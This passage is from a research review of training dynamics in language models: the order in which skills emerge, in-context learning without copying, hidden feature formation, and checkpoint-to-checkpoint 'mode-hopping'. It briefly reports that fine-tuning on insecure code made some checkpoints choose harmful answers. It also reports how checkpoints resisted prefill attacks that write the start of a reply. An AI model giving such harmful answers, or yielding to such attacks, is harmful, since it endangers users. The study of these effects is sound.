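The three views make different predictions about how skills develop during training. Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts that a model should learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and keep each one. If models build abstractions that transfer, they should learn simple skills before the composite skills that depend on them. If general solutions compete with memorised ones, a model may shift from pattern matching to general procedures. Such a shift may not last, because general solutions sometimes faded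 in small networks.

### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in much the same order in different models and that composite skills emerge after the skills they combine. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks chain simple ones together, for example by turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, for up to a trillion tokens of training.

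A task $\tau$ emerges in model $m$ at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy, $a_{\tau,m}(t)$, exceeds a threshold, usually 80%:

$$t^*_\tau(m) = \min\{\,t : a_{\tau,m}(t) > 0.8\,\}$$

The models learned skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes between upper and lower case, word forms, translation, and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Two models trained on very different data, one with much more computer code, had a correlation of 0.87.

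Some of this agreement may come from shared failures, because tasks that a model never learned all count as emerging last. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a share of each model's best score instead of a fixed value, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They point out that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score early while still doing the task badly.

Composite tasks emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of the 76 cases counted. The hypothesis predicts this, but it would often happen even if the model learned composites separately. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors. It then gets the combined task right only 72% of the time, which is below the threshold that both parts have passed.

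In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved finding a first letter. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the simple task is to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been the harder one.

Better evidence of shared structure comes from function vectors. Liu and colleagues left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from those of other tasks:

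$$\hat{a}_c(t) = k_c^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at time $t$, $k_c$ gives the similarity of their function vectors to the missing task's, and $K$ gives the similarities among those vectors. The constant $\lambda$ prevents extreme weights. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. Predicting from simple tasks alone raised the average error by 13.5 percentage points, though the shape of the curves was still mostly right. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps a general difficulty with chaining steps.

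More than one theory could explain why different models learn skills in the same order. Copying, for example, could come first because it is simple or because it is useful in almost any kind of document. Its early appearance also doesn't show that later skills depend on it.

### Learning without copying

Yin and Steinhardt left open whether function-vector heads would still form if training suppressed induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing what counts as an error in training. In "dax wug fep dax wug", an induction head can predict the second "wug", so their method ignores the model's prediction there. More generally, it ignores any position where the current token and the one before it have already appeared together, and averages the loss over the remaining positions, $U$:

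$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with this loss, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated string of random tokens 93.7% of the time, and the other model only 13.3%. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect, so the drop came from removing the reward for copying.

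The altered model still learned to do tasks whose answers it couldn't copy from the prompt, such as naming capitals. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues removed prompts whose examples happened to include the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, and both acquired the ability at about the same time. Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model and mattered for its answers.

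This is fairly strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need many strong induction heads to appear suddenly. It is weaker evidence that few-shot learning needs no copying at all, because the altered model still formed one strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The altered model may also have scored higher partly because it tended not to repeat words, which would help it avoid wrong answers that appear in the prompt. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one training run for each kind of model, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

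Olsson and colleagues found an early jump in the gap between a model's losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. Şahin and colleagues also measured this gap using only texts where copying couldn't predict either token, and the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. This means the jump mainly reflects the model learning to copy, while other kinds of in-context learning develop more gradually.

### Progress before the loss falls

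Learning can also go unnoticed before a sudden improvement. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten problems with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network of points. On six of them, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped sharply.

They trained simple decoders to look for intermediate results in the model's activations, such as the carry in addition. Some of these results were present before the loss fell. To test whether the model used them, they removed the direction $w$ that the decoder relied on:

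$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $b$ is the decoder's constant term. After the change, the decoder can no longer detect a carry. In a model that added 16-bit numbers almost perfectly, the change raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The finished model therefore used the carry, although this result doesn't show what the carry did while the loss was flat. Removing another feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference for 16-bit numbers but did for longer ones.

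So a jump in accuracy may mark the point when the last necessary part forms, not when learning begins. The parts didn't always form in the order that the algorithm uses them, and some that depend on each other appeared together. Many parts also became harder to detect after the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have replaced them with other representations, but didn't investigate this. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports that most features in language models begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones begin to form later.

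### Sudden switches during pretraining

Liu and colleagues recorded when a model first became good at a task, which is weak evidence that it stayed good. When they repeated the analysis with a stricter rule, requiring three good checkpoints in a row, the average correlation was still 0.79. But their tasks didn't have an easy wrong answer for the model to give.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, designed prompts in which a simple pattern leads to one answer and the actual task to another. In their best-known test, the examples are correct sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here is a short version:

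```
8 - 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 - 189 = 3
68 - 60 = ?
```

A model that continues the sequence of answers gives 4, and one that does the subtraction gives 8. The full prompts have 32 examples, so the sequence leads to 33. Other tests use the same idea:

| Prompt | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Reviews with flipped labels, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
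| Claims that are obviously true or false, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |

Wen and colleagues ran these tests on checkpoints from two fully open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. On the sequence test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The other tests showed similar swings, which the team calls mode-hopping.

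In a sixth test, the prompt contained 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could identify him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Fine-tuning on insecure code also had inconsistent effects, making some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

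### Ruling out simpler explanations

Noise in the tests could produce swings like these, although Wen and colleagues averaged each result over four random selections of examples, and the same models' scores stayed stable on ten ordinary datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that accuracy with correct labels stayed between 80% and 100% on the review and topic datasets. However, *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that ordinary scores can also fluctuate between checkpoints, and that averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduces this.

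Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change, because each answer counts as either right or wrong. The team therefore measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the pattern answer, and that difference also swung.

They then tested whether the swings come from ordinary training noise, where each update can overshoot. A single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even when the step was very large. Merging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. These results suggest that the model's behaviour doesn't flip with every update, but it could still drift more slowly, since 20 billion tokens of training separate the checkpoints at 81% and 0%.

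Wen and colleagues have good evidence that the answers switch, but the model may not lose a skill when they do. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. A score of 0% means that the model preferred the next number in the sequence on practically every question. It could still have been computing the subtraction and giving the result only a slightly lower probability.

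Suppose only the two answers are possible, and the correct one's logit is 2 higher than the other's at one checkpoint and 2 lower at the next. Its probability falls from 88% to 12%, even though both mechanisms still work. The stable scores on ordinary mathematics problems fit this explanation. If it is right, a model could acquire skills in a regular order and keep them, while its tendency to use them instead of an easier pattern keeps changing.

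### Larger models and different datasets

Larger models followed the task more often. On film reviews with flipped labels, the large models often rose above 50%, while the small ones never did. On a letter-counting test where all the examples had the same answer, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 stayed near 0% throughout training. But larger models also switched back and forth, mostly on harder tasks. They also use more computation per token, and had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation.

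The models had seen 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size, so too little training doesn't explain the switching.

The whole model didn't switch at once, although the term "mode" may suggest that it did. With flipped labels, the correlation between a checkpoint's performance on sentiment and on topics was below 0.1. Even between two collections of film reviews, it was only 0.43, though it was high between paraphrased versions of the same collection. Wen and colleagues suggest that each dataset has its own misleading cues. Longer reviews, for example, contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which could make it harder for the model to follow flipped labels. Correlations were higher in larger models, so their behaviour was somewhat more uniform.

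### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues propose that the switching occurs because a model has limited room for circuits, so general circuits have to compete with shallow ones that formed earlier. They say the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. In an earlier version of their paper, they made this claim without the "may".

They have some evidence that the training data contribute to the model's switches between pattern matching and doing the sums. Starting from one checkpoint of OLMo3-32B, they continued training on text from stretches of the original run where the model had moved towards one or the other. Each selection kept the model's behaviour in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text led to more switching. The experiment covered only the sequence test, and the team describes it as preliminary. The developers had shuffled the original training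 data, so different stretches should have been much alike. If the data cause the switches, small differences in the text must have large effects, which is plausible when the two answers are nearly tied.

The role of limited capacity is still a hypothesis. Larger models do better, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also differ from small ones in other ways. In much smaller networks, Nguyen and Reddy found that which solution prevailed depended on the speed of learning rather than on limited capacity. Wen and colleagues didn't identify the competing circuits or measure how much capacity they use. They tested several measures of the complexity of a model's internal solution, but none reliably predicted which checkpoints would generalise, and those that did generalise could score high or low.

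Researchers could test this more directly by using activation patching on the checkpoint that scored 0% to disable the heads that continue number sequences. If the model then subtracted correctly, its subtraction circuit must have survived, and sequence continuation had only been overriding it. If it still failed, the circuit had probably weakened.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes smaller transformers that could follow either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. Some training runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences was stable in both cases, so the difference showed only on unfamiliar ones. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* similarly reports that the loss on individual texts can rise and fall suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

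### Judging a model by its final checkpoint

Most comparisons of models, including Wei and colleagues' work on flipped labels, test one finished version of each. If behaviour on such tests can change completely within 20 billion tokens of training, results from a single version are weak evidence about what models of that size can do. Measurements of which attention heads matter have the same limitation, since they also usually come from one checkpoint.

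The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After identical further training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. These results are promising, but they come from very few checkpoints of one model.

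Testing several checkpoints is a partial remedy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models with and without some early training on artificial data. On a grammar test, six of the 12 comparisons changed sign when the researchers averaged over several checkpoints instead of using only the last. One gain of 2.93 points became a loss of 0.28. No comparison changed sign on broader sets of tasks, so the last checkpoint was more reliable there.

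An average can also mislead when behaviour switches between checkpoints. On the sequence test, OLMo3-32B usually did the subtraction at two of three checkpoints and never did it at the other. Its average score of 54% would suggest instead that it had about an even chance of doing the subtraction on every question, so researchers need to report the individual scores as well.
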